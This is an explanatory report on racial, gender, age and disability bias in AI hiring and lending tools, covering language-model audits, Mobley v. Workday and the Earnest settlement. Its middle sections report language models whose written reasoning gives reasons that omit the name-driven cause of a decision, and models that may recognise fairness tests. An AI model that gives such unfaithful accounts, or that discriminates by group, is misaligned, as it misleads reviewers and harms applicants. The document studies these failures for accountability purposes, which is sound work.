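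Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates each, for real entry-level job postings in the US. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Most pairs got the same answer twice, so only the split pairs reveal anything about race. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white candidate got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black candidate did, and *N* the number of pairs, the gap in percentage points is:

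gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *N*

For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, giving a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white candidates. If the names made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs would have divided about evenly, so this result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

How an audit pairs names with applications can affect its result. In one part of the study reported in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found that applications with Black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale, while those with white names averaged 3.43. They had mistakenly attached the Black names to weaker applications. When they distributed the applications evenly between the two groups, the gap disappeared.

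A paired experiment shows whether changing the name on a résumé changes one model's answer to one prompt. Employers usually buy a product that adds its own prompts, filters and cutoffs to a model, and Wilson and Caliskan note that outsiders seldom get the access needed to test these products. None of the experiments below tested a screening product that an employer was using.

The method also misses discrimination that does not depend on the cue the researchers change. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) show this in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, using the files of 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, including résumés and transcripts of video interviews. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

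For the paired part of the study, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and asked 11 models to rate each version from 1 to 5. The models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The researchers estimate that the differences amount to a few percentage points in hiring rates, and are largest when the employer accepts only candidates with the top scores.

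They then had the models rate the applicants as they really were and calculated impact ratios. Almost every model would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule for at least one cutoff, although the ratios are imprecise because there were only 801 applicants. Deleting names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity changed GPT-3.5's ratios little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and sex from the remaining text, since people mention jobs and use dialects that are more common in one group than another.

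These ratios could reflect real differences in qualifications, the model's use of proxies for group membership, or both. But they show that a model could pass a paired test because it ignores names and still reject one group much more often. The paired test is closest to the legal idea of disparate treatment, while finding disparate impact requires counting outcomes among real applicants, as the pymetrics study did.

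### Which candidates the models favour

The study that did most to establish the idea that AI screening favours white men is one that Wilson and Caliskan published in 2024. They tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Screening with such a model works like a search engine. The software ranks each résumé *r* by its cosine similarity to the job description *j*:

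similarity = (*r* · *j*) / (‖*r*‖ ‖*j*‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Adding a name to the top of a résumé changes its list slightly, which can move the result above or below a cutoff.

Wilson and Caliskan combined 554 résumés with 80 first names and used three language models to compare them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they tested whether any group was over-represented in the top 10 percent of résumés for each job. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the 27 tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names were favored in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. Black men were not favored over white men in any test.

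These percentages measure how often an advantage appeared, not how large it was. The white names were also about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names, a ratio chosen to mirror the US population, so some of the preference may have been for familiar names.

Chat models, which answer a prompt in words, have mostly given different results. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) summarises an experiment by Jiafu An and colleagues in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, and Black men 0.30 points lower.

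Even a third of a point matters near a cutoff. If an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, GPT-3.5 raises a Black woman's chance of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lowers a Black man's by 1.4. Comparing all women with all men, or all Black candidates with all white ones, would partly hide these opposite effects.

Gao and colleagues tested the widest range of chat models, released between May 2023 and April 2026. Seven of them are shown here. A positive number means the model favoured white or male candidates.

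| Model | Released | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
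| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

No model released after 2023 significantly favoured white or male candidates. Most of the gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 42 percent of candidates, so its 3-point gap gives an impact ratio of roughly 0.93 for white candidates. GPT-3.5 accepted 91 percent, so its ratio is about 0.98, but a screener that accepts nearly everyone is of little use to an employer.

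### Why the results disagree

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train their models. This is plausible, but their only evidence about older models comes from GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues included other models from 2023 and found that these also generally leaned towards women and minority candidates. Three of the studies tested GPT-3.5 and got different results. It favoured white and male candidates in one, women and non-white candidates in another, and women but not Black men in the third. The researchers gave it different tasks and may have used different versions.

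The best evidence on training comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026). Developers first train a model to predict ordinary text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, a stage often called alignment. The paper compares ten pairs of models before and after alignment. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times, across 177 occupations. The candidates had different qualifications, and their résumés explicitly stated sex, race and disability.

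Alignment increased the advantage of women by 396 percent and that of Black candidates by 413 percent. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 percent. Across all the aligned models in the study, women were 13 percent more likely to be chosen than equally qualified men, Black candidates were 8 percent more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6 percent less likely than others. Human employers in earlier experiments gave Black candidates 32 percent fewer positive responses and disabled candidates 41 percent fewer.

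The percentage increases are so large partly because the models hardly responded to anything on the résumé before alignment, and a model that picks nearly at random cannot discriminate much. Alignment also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications, by 235 to 352 percent. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than that, and the disability penalty grew less.

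Wang and colleagues suggest that the training data explains why disabled candidates fared differently. In the safety data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, conversations advocating equality for disabled people were 34 percent rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40 percent rarer than those advocating racial equality. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not test it by retraining a model on different data.

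The type of model probably matters as well. Embedding models don't output decisions, so training that teaches a chatbot to decide fairly may have little effect on how an embedding model represents names. This could explain why Wilson and Caliskan's results differ from the later ones, but none of these studies tested it.

Finally, the same model can favor men on one task and women on another. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models by asking them to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1 to 3 percent on average. GPT-4o-mini's estimates averaged $899 more for the male versions, but Gao and colleagues found that it preferred women when choosing whom to interview.

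Keita and colleagues also changed the descriptions, for example by calling the men "decisive" and the women "empathetic", so the comparison is not exact. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap. An employer that used one model for both tasks could therefore interview slightly more women and offer them slightly lower salaries.

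### Tests of models from 2026

Vohra and Ravikiran tested more recent models than the other studies did. They tested two open models (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three commercial ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). They gave the models applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than white ones, with a margin of error of about a third of a point. They rated Black candidates 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

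They also found that an application's position in the list mattered at least as much as any effect of race or sex they measured. When the models ranked four applications, the one listed first gained about a tenth of a place on average. Applicants cannot find out where in the list the software put them.

The main results come from single applications and from lists in which the applications varied in quality. When asked later what those requests had been for, the models almost never described them as tests of fairness or bias. They usually did when Vohra and Ravikiran had shown them identical applications side by side under different names, and they ranked those applications as equal every time. The models may have been responding to signs of a test, but they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just mean that the contents were the same.

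The results are encouraging, but they come from only 12 basic applications for each type of decision. The prompts were also very short, and in earlier models bias was hardest to find with short prompts.

### Company details that bring bias back

Earlier researchers had found that a model stops favouring a race or sex if the prompt tells it not to. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, including one from the earlier research. The instructions ranged from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. They reduced bias to nearly zero when used with a simple prompt and real résumés from the information technology sector.

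The researchers then kept the instructions and added details that an employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture copied from its public careers page. In some versions of the prompt, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 percent.

The bias returned, and in every case it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small, an open model that anyone can download, went from a 2-point gap in interview rates to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when given the details from Meta's careers page.

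Mistral accepted about 40 percent of candidates in the realistic setting, so an 11-point gap means it accepted roughly 45 percent of Black candidates and 34 percent of white ones. That is an impact ratio of 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. US law prohibits disparate treatment whichever race it favours.

Meta's careers page says the company wants "as many different voices as we can get", which might have led the models to favor minority candidates. But when Karvonen and Marks removed all the language about diversity, the bias stayed about the same. They could not predict which combinations of details would produce bias. For instance, asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the researchers added the instruction to be highly selective.

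Another test replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Prestige could play some part in this, but Amazon's tool had the same weakness with women's colleges, except that it penalised candidates for the link.

These experiments used only about 110 résumés from one field and mostly left out the detailed job description that a real employer would supply, so they do not measure how biased any company's screening is. But they show that a vendor can test a model with a short prompt, find no bias, and sell a product that behaves differently once a customer adds its own details.

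### Reasons that leave out race and sex

Many LLMs write out what looks like a record of their reasoning before they answer, but an employer who reads it may still miss such bias. Karvonen and Marks tested this in a setting where Claude 4 Sonnet chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns reversed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

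One of these résumés belonged to an IT specialist with about 20 years of experience, mostly in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model accepted the candidate, and its explanation was that the experience was focused on government but the core skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the same candidate, partly for a "lack of modern tech company experience". Either explanation would satisfy a recruiter who saw it alone, but at least one is unfaithful because it doesn't explain why the decision changed with the name.

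In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. Their software has one language model read a few résumés and guess which attributes might influence a decision. It then rewrites many résumés with and without each attribute and compares the tested model's decisions. They call a bias unverbalized if it shifts the decisions significantly but the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

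All seven models tested showed such biases in hiring, of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Those involving race or sex all favoured Black or female candidates. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points. Nobody had thought to test for this preference, and it might be legitimate for some jobs.

In many other tests, the models' responses mentioned race or sex too often for the bias to count as unverbalized. But Arcuschin and colleagues also counted dismissals as mentions, such as a statement that an attribute was "not a factor", so not all of these mentions were admissions of bias.

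A better check is to change the name on the application and run the model again. The vendor can do this easily, and so can an employer with access to the prompt, but a rejected applicant cannot. One changed answer is weak evidence of bias, because Gaebler and colleagues found that ratings of the same application varied by around half a point on a five-point scale from run to run. It takes many comparisons to separate bias from this random variation.

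### Editing the model's representation of race and sex

Because instructions had proved unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the model from using race and sex at all. An LLM processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, so shifting an activation along that direction makes the model process the text as more or less like an example of the concept.

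To find the direction for race, they ran the model on invented texts about white people and about Black people and averaged the activations of each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction in which the groups differ. They divided each number by its usual variation, so that a few naturally large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction *u*. The position of an activation *v* along it is the product *v* · *u*, and the neutral point *b* is halfway between the positions of the two group averages. While the model reads a résumé, the method replaces every activation with:

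*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

Suppose that the texts about white people average 4 on this scale and those about Black people average 2, so the neutral point is 3. If a résumé puts the model at 3.8, the method subtracts 0.8 along the race direction, and if it puts the model at 2.1, the method adds 0.9, so both end up at 3. The method doesn't change anything at right angles to that direction, which should include most of the model's information about the candidate's experience. It makes the same correction for sex, at every layer.

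Karvonen and Marks tested this edit on four open models, and it reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most settings and less than 2.5 points in all of them. The directions came from invented texts about names and explicit labels, but the edit also reduced bias from college affiliations. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race from the colleges and using it.

The edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But raising the disfavoured groups to the level of the favoured ones would increase the average acceptance rate by only about half of each gap, so the edit probably altered other judgements too.

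This edit requires access to the model's activations, so the model's developer or a vendor that runs an open model itself could make it, but an employer that reaches a commercial model over the internet cannot. The edit also would not remove every disparity in outcomes. If a model scores applicants higher for an unbroken work history and one group has more career breaks, the impact ratio can stay low even when the model has no usable representation of who belongs to which group.

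### Whether human reviewers correct the model

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington experiment, biased recommendations from a language model changed people's hiring decisions. Employers often say that software only advises and a person decides, but this protects applicants only if the person notices when the advice is biased.

Automation bias is one likely reason. Another is that reviewers see very little evidence of the software's bias. A reviewer checking Todd Baker's rejection would have read a sensible paragraph about his military background, but would never have seen Tamika Williams's acceptance, because she would not exist in a real applicant pool. If the software passes on only a shortlist, the reviewer may not see the rejected candidates. To notice a gap of a few points, someone would have to tally hundreds of decisions, which the employer's software can do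 more easily than a recruiter can.

New York City's audit law exempts firms that use AI alongside human decision-makers from its disclosure rules. Wilson and Caliskan criticise this exemption because firms judge for themselves whether they qualify. They argue that regulators should examine the combination of person and software as closely as software that decides alone.

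## Mobley v. Workday: what a rejected applicant can find out

Pymetrics opened its records voluntarily, and none of the language-model experiments tested a product that an employer was using. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit filed in February 2023 in the federal district court in San Francisco, is the best-known attempt to make an unwilling vendor hand over evidence about hiring software that employers use. Workday sells software for collecting job applications, managing staff and running payroll, and says that more than 11,500 organisations use it. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate.

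### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and been rejected every time. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* gives one example from the court documents, in which he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Four other applicants over 40 later joined him. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit* reports that they say they submitted over 3,000 applications.

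If a rejection arrives in the middle of the night, within an hour of the application, software probably sent it. But AI may not have made the decision, because recruiting software can also apply a simple rule the employer chose, such as rejecting everyone without a nursing licence.

The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application independently had a 7.6 percent chance of success, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be 0.924¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 2,700. For someone applying to more competitive jobs, with a 2 percent chance each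 time, it would be about 1 in 8. Mobley cannot tell which figure is closer to his case, and even if he could, he would not know whether his age, his race or stronger competitors explained his rejections.

### When a vendor is liable

US discrimination laws cover employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday argued that it was none of these. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. In July 2024 she ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be an agent because its customers had plausibly delegated to it the work of advancing and rejecting applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

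The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) uses a spreadsheet example to show the limits of this theory. If an employer used Excel to sort people by age and refused to interview those above a cutoff, Excel's maker would not be liable as an agent, because the software would only be carrying out the employer's rule. Mobley alleged that Workday's software does more, recommending some candidates and rejecting others by its own criteria.

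Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those based on disparate impact. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her reasoning that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation that Workday's AI relied on biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the decision established that a vendor can be liable but did not decide whether Workday is.

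The ruling makes a large practical difference. If applicants could sue only employers, Mobley would have needed evidence from more than 100 companies.

### What the tools tell a recruiter

Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and from the applicant's résumé or application form. It then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or reports that the result is pending or that it could not score the application.

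The other two tools came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight shows a recruiter how closely an application fits the job requirements. Fetch searches current employees and past unsuccessful applicants, and suggests some of them for other openings. People whom Fetch does not suggest have not applied for the new job and do not get a rejection, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

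In his complaint, Mobley also challenged a Workday connector that, he alleged, let employers use pymetrics assessments trained only on their current staff. Workday told the court that the connector merely gives employers access to other companies' AI. Workday's latest brief lists only Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch as the features in dispute.

In a statement to HR Dive (2026), Workday said its recruiting tools are not trained to use "or even identify" race, age or disability. Even if this is accurate, a graduation year could act as a proxy for age.

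### Who belongs in the case

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which people must choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and the software then either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

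Workday objected that nobody could meet this definition because Workday does not make recommendations. Lin answered that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match could count as being denied a recommendation, but she did not yet decide exactly where to draw the line. Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform during the period, which could mean hundreds of millions of potential plaintiffs. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed.

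Certification at this stage requires little evidence, and its only effect is that the court notifies people who may want to join. Lin later added applicants whom the HiredScore tools had assessed, and she approved the notice plan in December 2025. The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, and more than 15,000 people joined.

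An applicant generally cannot tell whether they meet the definition, because employers can switch the AI features off and many do not use them. Baltimore's human resources director said the city uses Workday but has not turned on its AI résumé screening (Marbella, 2026, *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*). An applicant rejected there could reasonably but wrongly blame Workday's AI.

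Workday has more of this information. Its lawyers told the court that the company can see which customers have enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up the score that Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. The opacity is deliberate in the sense that contracts and company policy keep these records from the applicant, even though telling someone that the model rated their application "low" would not require understanding how the model works.

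### What the plaintiffs have tried to obtain

To show disparate impact, the plaintiffs need to know how often the tools favoured applicants from different groups. They asked for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests.

*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, describes the dispute over the bias tests. The plaintiffs argued that attorney-client privilege protects conversations with lawyers rather than facts, and that involving a lawyer does not turn a technical test into legal advice. They also argued that Workday had given up any privilege by promoting its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by sharing some of the Spotlight test data with an outside auditor.

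Beeler sided with Workday because its lawyers had chosen the data for the tests, the tests were done to obtain legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to a regulator. The privilege covers the test data, code and results. Lin upheld the decision on June 24.

Workday can therefore keep saying publicly that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", as it told Claims Journal (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026), without showing anyone the results. Houston Harbaugh warns that a company would risk losing the privilege if it used favourable results to defend itself in court. That limits what Workday can prove, but it doesn't help an applicant find out what the tests showed. The ruling also gives other vendors a reason to have their lawyers run bias tests, which would make the results harder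 for outsiders to obtain.

Workday stores its customers' data, but its contracts leave ownership with each employer, so Beeler found that Workday did not have the control over it that the discovery rules require. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers had responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

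Some of the delay was the fault of the plaintiffs' lawyers. They received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any by January 2026, two days before their class-certification motion was due. Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". She questioned whether they could adequately represent so many people.

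Beeler did order Workday to hand over the reports it files with the government on its own workforce, because the company uses the same AI tools in its hiring. The reports may show what Workday knew about demographic gaps, though not how the tools treated applicants.

### The 2026 rulings on which claims can proceed

In March 2026 Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can bring such claims. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the federal age claim could fail regardless of the evidence.

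On June 22 she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there, because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Under state law, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct even if the employer is not.

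The judge also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, pursue a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. In the same ruling, she dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not sought permission to add it.

### The arguments for the March 2027 hearing

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could lead it to favor applicants who resemble current staff. Workday disputes that it trains its AI this way. The plaintiffs also point to the speed of the rejections and to Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have signalled his race.

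The Morehouse argument is plausible, but the direction of any effect is uncertain. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, language models favoured candidates linked to Morehouse. Those models were not Workday's tools, so the results don't rule out bias in Workday's tools.

Lin accepted the plaintiffs' best argument for suing as a group when she certified the age claim. Whether a tool disadvantages older applicants is a question about the tool, and statistics from many applicants can answer it better than any one person's history. The applicants' different qualifications do not prevent a group comparison, and the tool may show no disparity at some employers even if it has one overall. But as with pymetrics, anyone analysing the data would also need to check individual positions.

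Workday replied on November 10 by opposing the classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data, that each customer configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It says there is "no evidence" that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000-plus people who joined the age claim.

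If Workday is right about that, the collective has a serious problem, since the tools could not have harmed people they never assessed. But the plaintiffs did not have the records that would settle the question, and missing evidence does not show that the tools never assessed these people. Lin could have the customers' records checked, or decide that checking so many people individually makes a group lawsuit impractical.

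Workday adds that the data from discovery do not contain applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without ages, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for people over 40. In 2025 Lin had suggested estimating age from graduation years or work history, as another court had done in a case against Google. These estimates would misclassify some people, such as those who went to university late, but might be accurate enough to reveal a large gap.

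Finally, Workday says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools as from the nearly 500 that had not. This is good evidence that applicants can't tell from the outcome whether AI screened them. It also suggests that fewer than one in five of these employers used the disputed features.

It is much weaker evidence that the tools are fair. Suppose 30 percent of younger applicants and 20 percent of older ones get interviews at employers that use a tool, while 25 percent of both groups get them elsewhere. The tool's impact ratio for older applicants is 0.67, but most older applicants report rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. People who join a lawsuit over rejections are especially likely to report them. A useful test would compare interview rates for younger and older applicants with and without the tool,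 and check whether the employers differed in other ways.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and decide whether the applicants can sue as a group. A ruling against them would not mean that the tools are fair, but most people would have to sue individually, and few could justify the cost over one rejected application.

### Laws that require audits or notices

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is meant to give applicants some of this information without a lawsuit. An employer that uses a covered hiring tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by race and sex but does not have to cover age or disability, so it would not have produced the evidence that the age collective lacks.

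The law also exempts employers whose software only assists a human decision, an exemption that Wilson and Caliskan criticise. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. But the city has rarely looked for violations. The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

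Relying on complaints makes little sense when the violation may be a failure to tell people that the tool exists. An inspector can check whether an employer has posted an audit, but also needs to know whether the employer uses a covered tool, and often has to ask the employer or the vendor to find out.

Connecticut's SB 5 addresses liability more directly by barring employers, since October 1, 2026, from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. Mills calls this provision the strictest of its kind in any US state. It should stop employers from escaping responsibility by blaming the software, but an applicant still needs evidence of discrimination to support a claim.

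The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. It requires developers to manage risks, check their data for bias and document how the system works, and it requires employers to tell applicants that they are using it. The Act also includes a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for it, which would address an applicant's question more directly than a published audit. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

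The US government has meanwhile reduced its role. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC had supported Mobley in 2024, citing guidance on adverse impact and AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

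An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone sues, which a rejected applicant cannot do. With the retreat, applicants therefore lose a source of evidence as well as the agency's support. Lin's ruling on California law also becomes more important, because the order does not bind states.

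### The Eightfold suit

A January 2026 lawsuit uses credit-reporting law to seek applicants' access to their information. The plaintiffs accuse Eightfold AI, a hiring platform, of compiling reports on job applicants without their knowledge or consent. They say it collected personal information from unverified outside sources and ranked candidates by their "likelihood of success".

They argue that these reports fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers employment background checks. Before obtaining such a report, an employer must tell the applicant and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of it, the employer must provide a copy and a description of the person's rights. The company that compiled the report must investigate anything in it that the person disputes. Lenders have a separate duty to give reasons when they refuse credit.

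The plaintiffs do not have to prove that Eightfold's software treats any group worse, so they can avoid much of the evidence problem in the Workday case. They do have to show that the law applies, and that will depend heavily on where Eightfold gets its data. A company has a better argument that it is not producing a consumer report if it only processes what an applicant submits to an employer than if it adds information from elsewhere.

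If the plaintiffs win, an applicant could find out that a score exists and correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification before the employer decides. That would help with individual errors, but it would not reveal whether the software disadvantages a group.

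## Earnest: a student lender's automated underwriting

US lenders, unlike most employers, must tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. In July 2025, Earnest Operations, a private student lender, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims about its underwriting, which is how it decides whether to lend and at what price. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state Attorney General's Office alleged that the company's models could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and that some of its rejection letters gave the wrong reasons.

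The details come from the settlement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any law. It settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation, so no court has tested the state's account. Investigators had, however, seen the company's policies and internal messages.

### From knockout rules to overrides

An application to Earnest generally went through three stages: "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two included knockout rules, fixed requirements that an applicant had to meet to be eligible. The company's models produced a score used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate.

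In the settlement, "AI model" means any algorithmic tool that Earnest used for automated lending decisions. Earnest launched student loan refinancing in 2015, and its model for that product began as a scorecard. People chose the inputs and their weights based on what they thought would predict default.

Until June 30, 2023, one of Earnest's knockout rules was to automatically refuse non-citizens who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence. Earnest applied the rule before they had submitted a full application, so even a doctor on a work visa with a high salary and no debts would have been refused. The state claims only that this rule "created a risk" of a disparate outcome by national origin.

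Human underwriters were the least predictable part of the process. Until 2018, they could override the model on approval and price, although written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but gave no guidance on how to balance them. An underwriter could give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if their score corresponded to a higher rate, and one adjustment could move an application across the approval threshold.

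In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. Earnest had no practice for recording how underwriters made exceptions, so even someone with full access to its files might not have been able to find out why two applicants with similar finances got different decisions.

The state also alleges that Earnest designed the model for a later product, new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, the new model could have inherited the underwriters' biases, as the British medical school's program inherited those of its selectors. How much bias carried over is unknown.

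### The default rate at an applicant's college

Until September 13, 2017, the refinancing scorecard included the cohort default rate, the US Department of Education's measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. The rate describes the college rather than the applicant.

Suppose two people earn the same salary, owe the same amount and have never missed a payment. A hypothetical scorecard gives each of them 640 points for their finances. It then adds 50 points for the college, minus 3 for every percentage point of its default rate *d*:

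score = 640 + 50 − 3*d*

The first applicant's college has a default rate of 2 percent and the second's has 12 percent, so the applicants score 684 and 654. If the lender requires a score of at least 670, it approves the first and refuses the second. If it requires 650, both get a loan, but the second may pay more interest.

This becomes a racial disparity when racial groups attend these colleges at different rates. Imagine that Black and white applicants have equally good finances, but 40 percent of the Black applicants and 10 percent of the white ones went to colleges with high default rates. If the lender approves 30 percent of applicants from those colleges and 70 percent of everyone else, it approves 54 percent of Black applicants and 66 percent of white ones. The impact ratio is 0.82, even though the scorecard does not use race.

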